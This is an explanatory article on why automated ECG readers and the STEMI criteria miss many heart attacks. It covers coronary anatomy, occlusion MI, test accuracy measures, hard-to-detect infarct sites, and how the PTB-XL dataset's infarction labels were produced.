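# Missed heart attacks in automated ECG reading: why infarction labels have low sensitivity and how thresholds should allow for it

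## Heart attacks, the ECG and what automated readers report

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a short recording of the heart's electrical activity, taken through electrodes on the chest and limbs. It is one of the first tests for a patient with chest pain. Most ECG machines carry software that reads the tracing and attaches labels such as "normal", "atrial fibrillation" or "inferior infarction". Infarction is the death of heart muscle in a heart attack. Infarction labels often have low sensitivity, which is the share of patients with the condition whom the test flags (called "recall" in machine learning). The patients it misses are false negatives. The causes of these misses include the heart itself, the recording, and how people build and test the software.

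### How a blocked artery kills muscle

Three main coronary arteries run over the surface of the heart and supply its muscle with blood. In most heart attacks, a fatty deposit in the wall of one of these arteries ruptures or erodes, and a clot forms on it that partly or completely blocks the artery.

The muscle beyond the block dies gradually. In animal experiments irreversible damage begins after about 20 minutes, according to *Diagnosis of myocardial infarction at autopsy*, a review for pathologists, and death then spreads over several hours from the inner surface of the heart wall to the outer. *Prospects for Precision Medicine in Acute Myocardial Infarction* describes the classic experiments from the 1970s, in which Reimer and colleagues closed a coronary artery in dogs for periods between 40 minutes and 24 hours. After 40 minutes they found dead cells only in the innermost layer, and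 they concluded that surgery or drugs could still save the outer layer for at least three and perhaps six hours. Reperfusion, or reopening the artery, usually with a catheter and a stent, saves whatever muscle is still alive at that point.

Human hearts seem to die more slowly. Hedström, Engblom and colleagues (2009), in *Infarct evolution in man studied in patients with first-time coronary occlusion*, measured two things in 16 patients: the area of muscle that the blocked artery fed, and the part of that area that was dead a week after doctors had reopened the artery. To these measurements they fitted a curve, with t as the minutes since the pain began and T₅₀ as the time at which half the threatened muscle is dead:

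dead share (%) = 100 / (1 + ((T₅₀ − 15) / (t − 15))²)

T₅₀ was 288 minutes in patients, compared with 181 in dogs and 37 in pigs. With that value, the curve predicts that about 3% of the muscle is dead after one hour, 13% after two, 27% after three and 61% after six. The later figures are weak because only one of the 16 patients had an artery closed for longer than 245 minutes, and because the researchers excluded anyone with visible collateral vessels, which carry blood around the blockage and can keep muscle alive for longer.

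A blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, confirms the diagnosis but is slow to turn positive. In the current international definition, *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, Mills, Newby and colleagues put the first detectable rise at two to three hours after symptoms start. They warn that about one in six patients with a typical heart-attack ECG initially has a troponin level below the diagnostic limit. In those hours, doctors often rely on the ECG to decide who goes straight to the catheter laboratory.

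### Which lead faces which wall

The left anterior descending artery feeds the front of the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber), part of its left side, and the front two-thirds of the septum, the wall between the two ventricles. The circumflex artery runs round the left side towards the back. The right coronary artery feeds the right ventricle and, in most people, the underside of the left ventricle. *Coronary Dominance on Coronary CT Angiography* (Prada Mancilla, Díaz and Ortiz, 2026) reports that, in scans of 677 patients, the branch to the underside came from the right coronary artery in 89.7%, from the circumflex in 8.0% and from both in 2.3%.

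A standard ECG has twelve leads. Each lead shows the heart's electrical activity from one direction, as the voltage between a positive pole at one place on the body and a reference elsewhere. The six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) cover the vertical plane. The six chest leads, V1 to V6, run from the right of the breastbone round to the left side of the chest.

In every lead, each heartbeat produces a sharp spike, the QRS complex, when the ventricles activate. A nearly flat stretch called the ST segment follows, and then a rounded T wave as the muscle recovers. When an artery closes, current flows across the border between injured and healthy muscle and shifts the ST segment. *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram* (Wagner, Macfarlane and colleagues, 2009) explains that the segment rises in leads whose positive pole lies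 over the injured region and falls in leads that point the opposite way. The groupings below follow the Brazilian cardiology guideline *III SBC Guidelines on the Analysis and Issuance of Electrocardiographic Reports*, except in the last row.

| Wall of the left ventricle | Leads that face it | Usual artery |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior (front) and septum | V1–V4 | Left anterior descending |
| Lateral (left side) | I, aVL, V5, V6 | Circumflex, or branches of the left anterior descending |
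| Inferior (underside) | II, III, aVF | Right coronary in about nine people in ten, otherwise circumflex |
| Posterior (back) | None of the twelve; extra leads V7–V9 on the back | Circumflex or right coronary |

A site label such as "anterior infarction" names the wall of the heart, which the reader infers from the leads. Wagner and colleagues advise against calling the leads "anterior" or "inferior", because a lowered ST segment in V1 and V2 often mirrors an injury at the back of the heart. The Brazilian guideline has dropped the term "posterior wall", while Mills and colleagues still write of posterior infarction, so two readers can give the same infarction different names.

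### The STEMI criteria and the rival division by occlusion

The STEMI criteria (for ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction) are the guideline rule that calls for emergency reperfusion. The reader measures the ST segment at its first point, the J point, where the QRS complex ends. As Mills and colleagues state the rule, there must be new elevation in at least two neighbouring leads, of at least these amounts:

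- in V2 and V3, 2.5 mm for men under 40, 2 mm for men aged 40 or over, and 1.5 mm for women of any age;
- in all other leads, 1 mm.

One millimetre on the printout is 0.1 millivolts. The cut-offs differ because healthy people have some elevation at the J point, mostly in V2 and V3, and men have more than women. So a woman of 35 with 2 mm in both leads meets the criteria, but a man of 35 with the same tracing does not. The rule does not apply to patients with a thickened left ventricle or left bundle branch block (a fault in the heart's electrical conduction), because both conditions shift the ST segment even without a heart attack.

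"Neighbouring" leads are next to each other anatomically. The standard printout shows V1 to V6 in anatomical order, but not the limb leads, whose order would be aVL, I, inverted aVR, II, aVF, III. Wagner and colleagues wanted machines to be able to print the limb leads in this order, as machines in Sweden had done for 25 years.

A heart attack is called an NSTEMI (non-ST-elevation infarction) when a troponin test detects it but the ECG does not meet the criteria for STEMI. The ECG can show anything from ST elevation half a millimetre too low to a completely normal tracing. *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Zimmerli, Dupre and colleagues, 2026) summarises the guidelines, which call for immediate angiography (an X-ray of the coronary arteries with injected dye) in STEMI and generally for angiography within 24 hours in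 NSTEMI.

STEMI is treated urgently because an artery is blocked, and ST elevation is only a sign of the blockage. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy of ST-segment elevation* (de Alencar Neto, Scheffer and colleagues, 2024) pooled three studies with 23,704 patients. ST elevation had a sensitivity of 43.6% for acute coronary occlusion, so it missed more than half of the blocked arteries. Its specificity was 96.5%, so it was seldom present in patients without an occlusion. However, the review pooled only three studies, and their results differed considerably.

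Research on NSTEMI patients supports this. *Prevalence and outcome of patients with non-ST segment elevation myocardial infarction* (Hung, Chen and colleagues, 2018) combined 25 studies with 60,898 NSTEMI patients and found a blocked culprit artery in 34% on average. Mills and colleagues give a lower figure, up to one in four. Much of the gap seems to come from how "blocked" is defined. The introduction to a Swedish study, *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, gives 25% for arteries with no flow and 34% when arteries with minimal flow are included.

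Some cardiologists therefore want to classify heart attacks by the state of the artery. Occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) is a heart attack caused by a completely or almost completely blocked coronary artery, whatever the ECG shows. *Além do Paradigma IAMCSST-IAMSSST*, a proposal from a São Paulo heart institute, explains that a patient with a blocked artery but no ST elevation does not, by definition, have a STEMI, so the case isn't counted as a missed one. The error has no name and STEMI registries don't record it, which is one reason so few studies have measured the sensitivity of the criteria.

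The older division has a practical advantage, because a paramedic can apply the STEMI criteria at the roadside with a ruler. Only angiography can prove an occlusion, and by then the drugs given on the way may have dissolved the clot. Researchers also define "almost completely blocked" differently; Zimmerli and colleagues counted any narrowing of 90% or more. In the pooled studies, readers who looked for signs of occlusion beyond ST elevation reached a sensitivity of 78.1% at a specificity of 94.4%. That is a large gain in sensitivity for about two extra false alarms per hundred patients without an occlusion, but it requires skilled readers, and the evidence comes from the same three studies.

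The 2026 definition partly addresses the critics' objections. It keeps the millimetre rule but also lets doctors diagnose STEMI from certain other patterns that suggest an occlusion, such as hyperacute T waves (broad and too tall for the QRS complex before them). It is less clear how well each pattern identifies an occlusion. *Evidence for Electrocardiographic Patterns Identifying Acute Coronary Occlusion* (Grimes and Maria, 2026) found 42 studies of patterns without ST elevation and described the patterns' adoption in guidelines as limited and inconsistent.

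### Three kinds of automated reader

Rule-based programs are the oldest kind and the one inside most hospital machines. Two of the best known are the Glasgow program, from the University of Glasgow, and Marquette 12SL, which GE HealthCare sells. Such a program measures the height and duration of every wave in every lead of the digital recording, applies criteria that experts have written to those measurements, and prints a list of statements. For example, Wagner and colleagues say the printout should suggest an extensive anterior infarction from a blockage near the start of the left anterior descending artery when the ST segment is elevated in I, aVL and V1 to V4 and depressed in II, III and aVF. Developers may tune the cut-offs on stored ECGs, but the medical content comes from the written criteria, so the program misses any pattern the criteria don't cover.

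A multi-label neural network learns from labelled ECGs instead of following written criteria. It takes in the waveform as twelve series of voltages and gives a separate score between 0 and 1 for each of dozens of labels. Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its scores match the labels on a large set of old ECGs. The software then reports a label when its score reaches a threshold, which somebody has to choose for each label. One common training set is PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 recordings. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* (Tomala and Kłaczyński, 2026) describes a benchmark in which networks classify these recordings using 71 labels. The labels come from cardiologists' reports on the ECGs and did not require anyone to check the coronary arteries. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for acute myocardial infarction detection*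 (Lee, Ahn and Yang, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of infarction detection, 50 of which used public datasets.

Dedicated occlusion detectors assess only whether a coronary artery is blocked now. The best known is Queen of Hearts, from the Slovak company Powerful Medical, which doctors can use through the smartphone app PMcardio. The user photographs a paper ECG, the app converts the photo to waveforms, and a neural network gives a score for occlusion. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, the developers trained the first version on more than 18,000 ECGs and later versions on more than 200,000. The training target was an angiogram showing a culprit artery with a total block or a critical narrowing, together with a raised blood marker and a review of the full clinical record.

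These detectors differ from other readers more in what they detect than in how they work. ECG-SMART, another occlusion detector, uses 73 measurements of the waveform, much as a rule-based program would, but a statistical model weighs them. The single-purpose systems do not all have the same target. DeepECG-AMI, also in Tomala and Kłaczyński's review, detects heart attacks that led to a procedure to restore blood flow, including many without an occlusion. Sensitivity figures for two systems may therefore refer to different diseases.

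### Four cells and a silent test

Every measure of a yes-or-no test is calculated from four counts. Zimmerli and colleagues showed 33 difficult ECGs to three cardiologists and asked whether they would send the patient for immediate angiography. The counts below are for the first cardiologist.

| | Occlusion (13 patients) | No occlusion (20 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (14) | 8 true positives | 6 false positives |
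| Not flagged (19) | 5 false negatives | 14 true negatives |

Sensitivity, from the left column, is 8 of 13, or 62%, and specificity, from the right column, is 14 of 20, or 70%. A doctor who already has a result will want the predictive values, which come from the rows. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 8 of 14, or 57%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it, here 14 of 19, or 74%.

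PPV and NPV depend on prevalence, the share of the tested group that has the condition. With p for prevalence,

PPV = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

NPV = specificity × (1 − p) / (specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p)

In the Swiss sample p was 39%, because the sample included only ECGs that had already puzzled an emergency doctor. The figure is much lower in an ordinary emergency department. The review *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* cites a series of 24,511 consecutive patients with chest pain, of whom 1.9% had an occlusion.

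In round numbers, 20 of every 1,000 such patients have an occlusion. A test that never flags anyone would be correct for the other 980, giving it an NPV of 98% and a specificity of 100%, but its sensitivity would be zero because it would miss all 20 occlusions.

If the pooled sensitivity of 43.6% and specificity of 96.5% hold for the same 1,000 patients, the STEMI criteria would find about 9 of the 20 occlusions, miss 11 and raise about 34 false alarms. PPV would be about 20%. NPV would be 98.8%, less than one percentage point higher than for a test that never raises an alarm. A reader with the first cardiologist's sensitivity of 62% and specificity of 70% would find 12 occlusions, three more than the STEMI criteria, but the NPV would be only a tenth of a percentage point higher, at 98.9%. That reader would also raise 294 false alarms, though a cardiologist would surely raise fewer on everyday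 tracings, most of which are easier than the Swiss ones.

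## Why some infarctions barely show on a 12-lead ECG

The STEMI criteria miss more than half of blocked arteries in the pooled studies. In some of the missed cases, the ECG contains other signs of the blockage that a better reader, human or machine, could find, but in others it contains almost none, so a better reader would not help. How much the ECG shows depends largely on where the injury is and what else is wrong with the heart.

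When a cardiologist widens a narrowed coronary artery with a balloon in a planned procedure, the inflated balloon blocks the artery for a few minutes. Researchers can then measure the ECG signal from an occlusion whose location and timing they know. Rodríguez-Carbó, Mincholé and Pueyo (2026), in *Characterizing acute ischemia via ECG*, analysed the ECGs of 102 such patients. They divided each patient's ST shift by the ordinary variation in that patient's ECG before the procedure. After 150 seconds, the median ratio was 68 with the balloon in the left anterior descending artery, 29 in the right coronary and 21 in the circumflex.

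The shifts were modest even with the artery shut. Among patients without an old infarction, the largest shift in the first four minutes had a median of about 1.6 mm, and in a quarter of them it was about 0.7 mm or less. The balloons stayed inflated for little more than four minutes on average, so a real heart attack may well produce larger shifts. The amount of muscle without blood explains much of the variation but probably not all of it. In the 35 patients who had perfusion scans, a circumflex balloon cut off blood to more muscle than a right coronary one (a median extent of 21% against 12%) but produced a smaller signal.

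### Lateral infarction

The circumflex artery supplies the lateral wall through its marginal branches, and the left anterior descending artery supplies it through its diagonal branches. Some people also have a vessel between the two, the ramus intermedius. *Isolated ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction Involving Leads I and aVL* reports that a blockage in any of these vessels can raise the ST segment in leads I and aVL alone. Many of these branches are small and supply little muscle.

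Of the four lateral leads, I and aVL face the upper part of the heart's lateral wall, and V5 and V6 face the lower part. The STEMI criteria require 1 mm of ST elevation in two neighbouring leads, so an infarct high on the lateral wall generally has to produce 1 mm in both I and aVL. The lateral leads are also further from the ventricular wall, which can lower the voltages they record, according to Horie, Hamaya and colleagues (2022) in *Synthesized 18-Lead Electrocardiogram in Diagnosing Posterior STEMI-Equivalent Acute Coronary Syndrome*.

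Onoda and Ishikawa (2026), in *A Case of a High Lateral Acute Myocardial Infarction Caused by Occlusion*, describe a 61-year-old man who came to hospital 50 minutes after his chest pain began. His ECG showed no obvious change and his troponin was negative. Eleven hours after onset, his troponin was positive, but the only new ECG finding was an inverted T wave in aVL. Angiography showed a blocked first diagonal branch.

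The ECG detects about 32% to 50% of acute circumflex occlusions, according to estimates in *Non‐ST‐elevated myocardial infarction with “N” wave on electrocardiogram and culprit vessel in left circumflex*. The missed cases are then classed as NSTEMIs. In *Clinical and Electrocardiographic Characteristics in NSTEMI Patients With Acute Total Occlusion* (2025), the circumflex was the culprit in 53.3% of NSTEMI patients with a completely blocked artery. In a national registry described in *Impact of acute total occlusion of the culprit artery on outcome*, the circumflex was also the most commonly blocked artery in NSTEMI, but it was infrequently blocked in STEMI.

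Other ECG signs may recover part of this loss. The "N" wave is a late deflection that researchers attribute to delayed activation of the heart muscle. In one group of NSTEMI patients, it identified culprit lesions in the circumflex artery with a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 96%. Another proposed sign, the "South African flag", combines ST elevation in I, aVL and V2 with ST depression in III, leads that the criteria do not consider together. Grimes and Maria found no primary study of this sign that met their inclusion criteria.

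### Posterior infarction

No standard lead sits over the back of the heart, so a posterior injury appears upside down in V1 to V3. *Reevaluating STEMI* lists the signs: horizontal ST depression, an upright T wave, and a tall, wide R wave (the upward part of the QRS complex). A reader who looks only for ST elevation will miss these signs, and one who notices the ST depression may mistake it for a temporary shortage of blood at the front of the heart.

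Staff can confirm a posterior infarction by recording leads V7 to V9 from the left side of the back, where 0.5 mm of ST elevation is enough. They seldom do this in routine practice because they have to move electrodes from the chest. Many doctors also don't consider posterior infarction. In a test described in *Hyperdominant Left Circumflex Artery Challenging Conventional Paradigms and Current Guideline Recommendations*, only 38% of 117 doctors recognised it as a possibility when given an ECG consistent with posterior ischaemia.

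Posterior infarctions sometimes cause no ST depression in the anterior leads. *Isolated posterior ST-elevation myocardial infarction* reports that when Aqel and colleagues inflated a balloon in the circumflex artery of 53 patients, the ST segment rose in the posterior leads with no shift in any other lead in 11% of them. Grimes and Maria cite a 2026 systematic review in which about 20–25% of the posterior infarctions visible in V7 to V9 had no anterior ST depression. They also found two studies in which anterior ST depression had a sensitivity of only 20–27% for an occluded artery, at a specificity of 92–96%. Those studies tested for occlusion rather than specifically for posterior infarction, so some of the missed occlusions may have affected other parts of the heart.

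It is unclear how many patients this affects. Posterior infarction makes up 15–21% of all infarctions, but it usually accompanies an inferior or lateral one, which the reader may still detect. *Pitfalls in Electrocardiographic Diagnosis of Acute Coronary Syndrome in Low-Risk Chest Pain* puts the isolated share at about 5% of posterior infarcts, or roughly 1% of all infarctions. But Vogiatzis and colleagues needed posterior leads to diagnose STEMI in 28 of 186 patients with acute coronary disease, and 11 of the 28 had no suggestive abnormality on the standard tracing. The 5% is probably too low, because doctors who don't use posterior leads fail to count isolated cases.

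The disagreement over posterior infarction is about its location as well as its name. *A counterpoint paper*, which the International Society of Electrocardiology endorsed, denies that ST depression in V1 to V3 points to the inferobasal wall, the region that most doctors mean by "posterior".

### Inferior infarction

The QRS complex often has low voltage in the inferior leads (II, III and aVF). The ST shift can then be small too, but the criteria require a shift of 1 mm whatever the size of the complex.

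Lead aVL points in nearly the opposite direction to III, so its ST segment falls as the inferior leads rise. This is called reciprocal change, and it can be visible before the elevation reaches 1 mm. The limb leads are linked by simple arithmetic:

II = I + III

aVF = (II + III) / 2

aVL = (I − III) / 2

Suppose an early inferior infarction raises the ST segment by 0.8 mm in III and lowers it by 0.4 mm in I. The ST segment is then up by 0.4 mm in II and 0.6 mm in aVF, so no inferior lead meets the criteria, but it is already down by 0.6 mm in aVL. Because aVL can be calculated from I and III, it adds no new data for a computer that has those leads, but it gives a human reader a second place to look.

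There is little evidence for isolated reciprocal ST depression as a sign of infarction. *Identifying the culprit artery via 12‐lead electrocardiogram* pooled seven studies of ST depression in aVL, with 756 patients, but those studies tested whether it could be used to identify the blocked artery in patients who already had an inferior STEMI. Grimes and Maria found four sets of data on isolated reciprocal depression in patients without diagnostic ST elevation, and none defined the depression in millimetres.

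The Aslanger pattern is another sign of inferior infarction that the criteria miss. The ST segment rises in III but not in II or aVF, and falls in V4 to V6. According to *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*, this suggests an inferior infarction along with poor blood supply elsewhere in the heart. Only the study that first described the pattern met Grimes and Maria's inclusion criteria.

### Anterior infarction and the study of 53 occlusions

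Anterior infarction produces the largest signal because the left anterior descending artery supplies a lot of heart muscle. Readers miss it mainly because its early signs resemble normal variation.

The T wave often grows before the ST segment reaches the cut-off. *Impending Danger*, a case report, explains that lack of blood alters potassium currents, so the outer layer of the heart wall recovers sooner than the inner layer and the T wave becomes taller. These hyperacute T waves can turn into a classic STEMI within minutes. They are hard to distinguish from normal variants and from the effects of a thickened ventricle or high blood potassium. In 1,300 patients, a software score for their shape had a specificity above 98% but low sensitivity. In the rarer de Winter pattern, tall T waves follow an ST segment that starts below the baseline and slopes upwards. In the largest study Grimes and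 Maria found, 35 of 1,890 patients with anterior infarction (2%) had this pattern.

Early repolarisation, a common and usually harmless pattern with the J point above the baseline, causes the opposite error, a false positive. *Electrocardiographic Early Repolarization in an Emergency Setting* (Neupane, Seedat and Zahra, 2023) describes a 37-year-old man with severe chest pain and what looked like widespread ST elevation. His ECG had been the same a month earlier, and an angiogram had shown normal arteries.

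A formula given in *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* helps to separate this pattern from a subtle anterior occlusion:

score = 0.052 × QTc − 0.151 × QRS in V2 − 0.268 × R in V4 + 1.062 × ST in V3

QTc is the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, in milliseconds and corrected for heart rate. The other terms are heights in millimetres, with the ST segment measured 60 milliseconds after the J point. A score of 18.2 or more suggests an occlusion. For example, suppose two patients both have 2 mm of ST elevation in V3. The first has a QTc of 420, a QRS of 10 mm and an R wave of 8 mm, and scores 20.3, which suggests a blocked artery. The second has a QTc of 390 and a QRS and R wave of 18 mm each, and scores 14.9, which suggests a healthy variant. The difference comes entirely from parts of the tracing that the STEMI criteria don't use. The formula is only for distinguishing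 a blocked artery from a healthy variant after the doctor has ruled out more obvious signs of infarction.

Meyers, Sharkey and colleagues (2025), in *Failure of standard contemporary ST-elevation myocardial infarction electrocardiogram criteria*, checked every ECG recorded before angiography in all 53 patients from an existing case-control study who had a totally blocked left anterior descending artery. Twenty of the 53 (38%) never met the STEMI criteria, although 16 of those 20 had at least two ECGs. Their infarcts were about as large as the other patients', judging by peak troponin and the heart's pumping function.

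An expert who did not know the outcomes and Queen of Hearts, the occlusion detector, both identified the occlusion on the first ECG in all 20 cases. In a summary of the study, Markus lists hyperacute T waves in 85%, abnormal Q waves (a deep or wide first downward deflection of the QRS complex) in 70%, and reciprocal change in 50%.

The perfect score comes from only 20 patients, so the true sensitivity could be as low as about 83%. In a case-control study, researchers choose patients whose diagnosis they already know, and here 265 of the 808 had an occlusion, far more than in an ordinary emergency department. The 53 patients all had a blocked artery, so a reader who called every tracing an occlusion would also have scored 100%, and false alarms have to be counted in other patients. Robert Herman, who led the development of the detector, co-wrote the paper. The 38% is more reliable because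 it depends only on measurements of the tracing and an angiogram, but it applies only to total blockages of one artery.

### What can hide an infarction at any site

Left bundle branch block delays activation of the left ventricle and shifts the ST segment in the opposite direction to the QRS complex. Ventricular pacing has a similar effect. The Sgarbossa criteria for infarction are ST shifts that the block cannot explain: elevation of at least 1 mm in the same direction as the QRS complex, depression of at least 1 mm in V1, V2 or V3, or elevation of at least 5 mm in the opposite direction to the QRS complex. A modified version replaces the 5 mm threshold with 25% of the depth of the S wave (the downward deflection just before the ST segment).

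With an S wave 12 mm deep and 4 mm of ST elevation, the original rule is negative and the modified one is positive, because the elevation is 33% of the S wave's depth. With an S wave of 30 mm and 5 mm of elevation, the original rule is positive and the modified one is negative, because the elevation is only 17% of the depth. In a 2025 meta-analysis that Grimes and Maria cite, the modified rule raised sensitivity in left bundle branch block from 40% to 84%, while specificity fell from 97% to 93%. Both rules were applied to the same tracings, so the gain in sensitivity came entirely from changing the rule.

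There is less guidance for other conditions that can hide an infarction. Right bundle branch block can itself lower the ST segment in the front leads and so hide a posterior infarction, as *ECG Changes in a Case of Posterior Myocardial Infarction* illustrates. A thickened left ventricle produces tall QRS complexes with their own ST shifts. None of the 20 patterns in Grimes and Maria's review is specific to this condition, and an older ECG from the same patient is often the most useful aid.

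Rodríguez-Carbó and colleagues found little sign that an old infarction weakens the signal from a new one. The largest ST shift had a median of 1.7 mm in patients with an old infarction and 1.6 mm in the rest. The bigger problem is that old Q waves are usually permanent, so a single tracing may not show which damage is new. Mills and colleagues add that patients with bypass grafts or long-standing blockages can have a new occlusion without typical ST elevation.

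Any reader can miss an infarction because of when the ECG was recorded. A clot may dissolve and form again, and an ECG recorded while the artery is open won't show a current occlusion, though it may show signs of the last one. In Wellens syndrome, the T waves in V2 and V3 become partly or wholly inverted after the pain has gone, usually because a severely narrowed left anterior descending artery has reopened. An ECG can also be recorded too early, before a small shift has grown. Hospitals can make repeat tracings routine, which helps with both problems, but most of the 20 patients whom the criteria missed in the anterior study had had more than one.

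### Are small lateral infarcts harder to locate?

Simulations can isolate the effect of an infarct's position, which is hard to do with clinical data because patients differ in so many other ways. Li, Camps and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Enabling Cardiac Digital Twins of Myocardial Infarction Using Deep Computational Models*, built computer models of 49 people's hearts from MRI scans. They placed scars of set size, depth and position in each heart and calculated the resulting QRS complexes. A neural network then estimated the scar's location from the heart's shape and the QRS complexes.

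The table gives the average Dice score for the ten hearts kept for testing. This score is twice the overlap between the predicted and true scars, divided by their combined size, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap.

| Simulated scar | Inner layer only | Full thickness of the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive anterior | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Inferolateral | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Large lateral | 0.22 | 0.21 |
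| Small lateral | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Inferior | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The network scored lowest on small lateral scars in the inner layer, as expected. These scars also changed the QRS complex much less than large ones did. But size doesn't fully explain the low scores, since the network also did badly on large lateral scars, and at full thickness it did better on the small ones. It did about as badly on inferior scars. The network tended to confuse the lateral and inferior walls, which suggests that scars in different places can produce similar QRS complexes. The Dice score also penalizes errors on small targets heavily, because a slight displacement removes most of the overlap.

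So the simulation is better evidence of difficulty with lateral and inferior sites in general than with small lateral infarcts in particular. It is weak evidence about acute heart attacks because Li and colleagues simulated healed scars and left out the ST segment and T wave, where most of the early signal of an occlusion lies. They also tested how well the network could locate a scar that was always present, but a reader may detect an infarction without being able to locate it. One network's failure also doesn't prove that the information was missing.

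### What better reading can recover

A 12-lead ECG contains only eight independent signals, because any two limb leads determine the other four. Li and colleagues gave their network just those eight. The same limit applies to the "synthesized" 18-lead ECG that Horie and colleagues studied, which calculates V7 to V9 and three right-sided leads from the standard recording. The calculated leads can make a posterior infarction easier for a person to see, but they cannot restore a signal that never reached the twelve leads, whereas electrodes on the back can record it.

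*ECG-Based Detection of Early Myocardial Ischemia in a Computational Model* describes "electrically silent" ischaemia, which does not appear on the standard ECG or on maps made with dozens of electrodes across the chest. The same paper reports that ST elevation had a sensitivity of 45–73% in earlier studies, and that some researchers reached 80% or even 100% by using separate cut-offs for each region or by measuring the QRS complex and T wave. The extended STEMI criteria tested in Swedish emergency departments are another attempt to use more of the tracing.

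It is still unknown how many missed occlusions are due to poor reading and how many don't show on the ECG. Kadir, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Angiographic prevalence of occlusion myocardial infarction*, studied 481 patients at one Massachusetts hospital who had angiography for a suspected heart attack without ST elevation. Of the 98 with an occlusion, 29 (29.6%) had a first ECG classed as normal. The share among all occlusions would be lower, because the study excluded patients with ST elevation. Nearly a third of the 98 had their angiogram more than 24 hours after arrival, and in some of them the artery may have closed after the first ECG.

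"Normal" meant only that a tracing had no ST depression, inverted T waves or bundle branch block, so one with hyperacute T waves or half a millimetre of ST elevation could also have counted as normal. Kadir and colleagues warn that no expert re-read the tracings. They plan a blinded re-reading with criteria for occlusion, but they need new approval to use the records.

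## What an infarction label in the training data means

A neural network learns to reproduce the labels on its training ECGs, so its measured sensitivity is for whatever those labels record, which may be a blocked artery, a scar from years ago or the output of another program. Lee and colleagues found 48 definitions of the target in the 88 studies of infarction detection they reviewed. For the reference, 45 of the studies used labels that came with a public dataset, 22 used angiography, 16 used blood markers with a review of each case, and 5 used clinical diagnoses such as discharge codes.

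| Source of the label | Who decides | Acute and old infarctions | What a correct prediction proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of the tracing | A cardiologist, sometimes two | Mixed, unless the report gives a stage | The software agrees with the reader |
| Machine or routine report | The program in the ECG machine, or a doctor who may have seen its output | Mixed, unless the text gives an age | The software agrees with the program or the doctor |
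| Discharge code | Hospital staff, from the patient's notes | Separate codes | The patient received the diagnosis during that stay |
| Angiography with troponin | The cardiologist who does the angiogram, or a panel | Separate, because troponin rises only in new damage | An artery was blocked at about the time of the ECG |

### How PTB-XL got its labels

*PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the dataset's recordings, made from 1989 to 1996, were labelled. A cardiologist wrote the first report for 67% of the recordings and the ECG machine generated it for 31%; the rest had none. The researchers converted the text of each report into standard codes, which a second cardiologist could correct.

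This second check was not independent, because the second cardiologist was validating the first reading. Nobody kept a full record of which recordings had a second check, so the team claims only a single human validation for most of them. For 26% of recordings, it could not confirm that anyone had checked the labels, and it excluded these from the two portions of the data it recommends for validation and testing.

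The dataset has no troponin results or angiograms, so an infarction label means only that a person or a machine interpreted the tracing as showing an infarction. Before publication, another cardiologist re-read a sample of the test recordings and confirmed the labels. This gives some reassurance about careless errors, but two people reading the same tracing can miss the same infarction.

Fourteen codes count as infarction. Nine name a site, such as IMI for inferior, ASMI for anteroseptal, LMI for lateral and PMI for posterior. For simpler tasks, the dataset sorts the codes into anterior, inferior, lateral and posterior groups. Each code belongs to only one group, so anterolateral infarction counts as anterior and inferolateral infarction as inferior. Labels that name the lateral wall together with another wall are about four times as common as labels that name it alone, and none of the combined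 labels is in the lateral group. If a network trained on these groups reports "lateral" for an anterolateral infarction, that counts as a false positive.

The other five codes, which account for 413 labels, describe subendocardial injury, injury to the inner layer of the heart wall that may or may not end in infarction. *Source-Only Transportability of Engineered ECG Features for Healthy-Versus-Myocardial Infarction Classification* counts these as infarctions because PTB-XL does. But PTB-XL files 2,689 labels for "ischaemic" changes under ST and T-wave changes, so a tracing with ischaemic ST depression and no infarction code counts as a negative, although many NSTEMIs and some occlusions look like this.

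Each diagnostic label also has a certainty score, which the team derived from key words in the report:

- "cannot rule out" gives 15%;
- "consider", "suggest" or "likely" gives 35%;
- "possible", "maybe" or "probably" gives 50%;
- "consistent with" gives 100%;
- a statement without any such key word gives 80%.

The scale is crude, since "likely" ranks below "possible". A score of zero means the certainty is unknown, not that the finding is absent. The stored scores don't always follow the list. One report describes Q waves consistent with an old inferior infarction, which should give 100%, but the entry has 50%. This may be because the second cardiologist could change scores directly.

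Many users ignore the certainty scores. *Source-Only Transportability* counts a recording as an infarction if it has any of the 14 codes, whatever the score. A recording whose report says only that an inferior infarction "cannot be excluded" therefore becomes a positive example, with the same weight as a definite infarction.

### Acute, old and unknown infarctions in PTB-XL

PTB-XL has a field for the stage of the infarction, again taken from the wording of the report. The paper gives these counts:

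| Stage | Meaning | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Acute, early | 186 | 3.2% |
| I–II | Acute to subacute | 5 | 0.1% |
| II | Recent, subacute | 107 | 1.9% |
| II–III | Subacute to chronic | 943 | 16.5% |
| III | Old, chronic | 1,045 | 18.2% |
| Unknown | Uncertain or not known | 3,443 | 60.1% |

The 5,729 entries outnumber the infarction recordings because a recording can have two stages. The current release, which Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2022) published under the same title, has 5,469 infarction recordings.

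Only 191 entries, about 3% of the total, are acute (stages I and I–II). Among the 2,286 entries with a known stage, 8% are acute and 87% are in the two oldest categories. Some entries with an unknown stage could also be acute, but a cardiologist who saw an acute infarction would probably have mentioned it.

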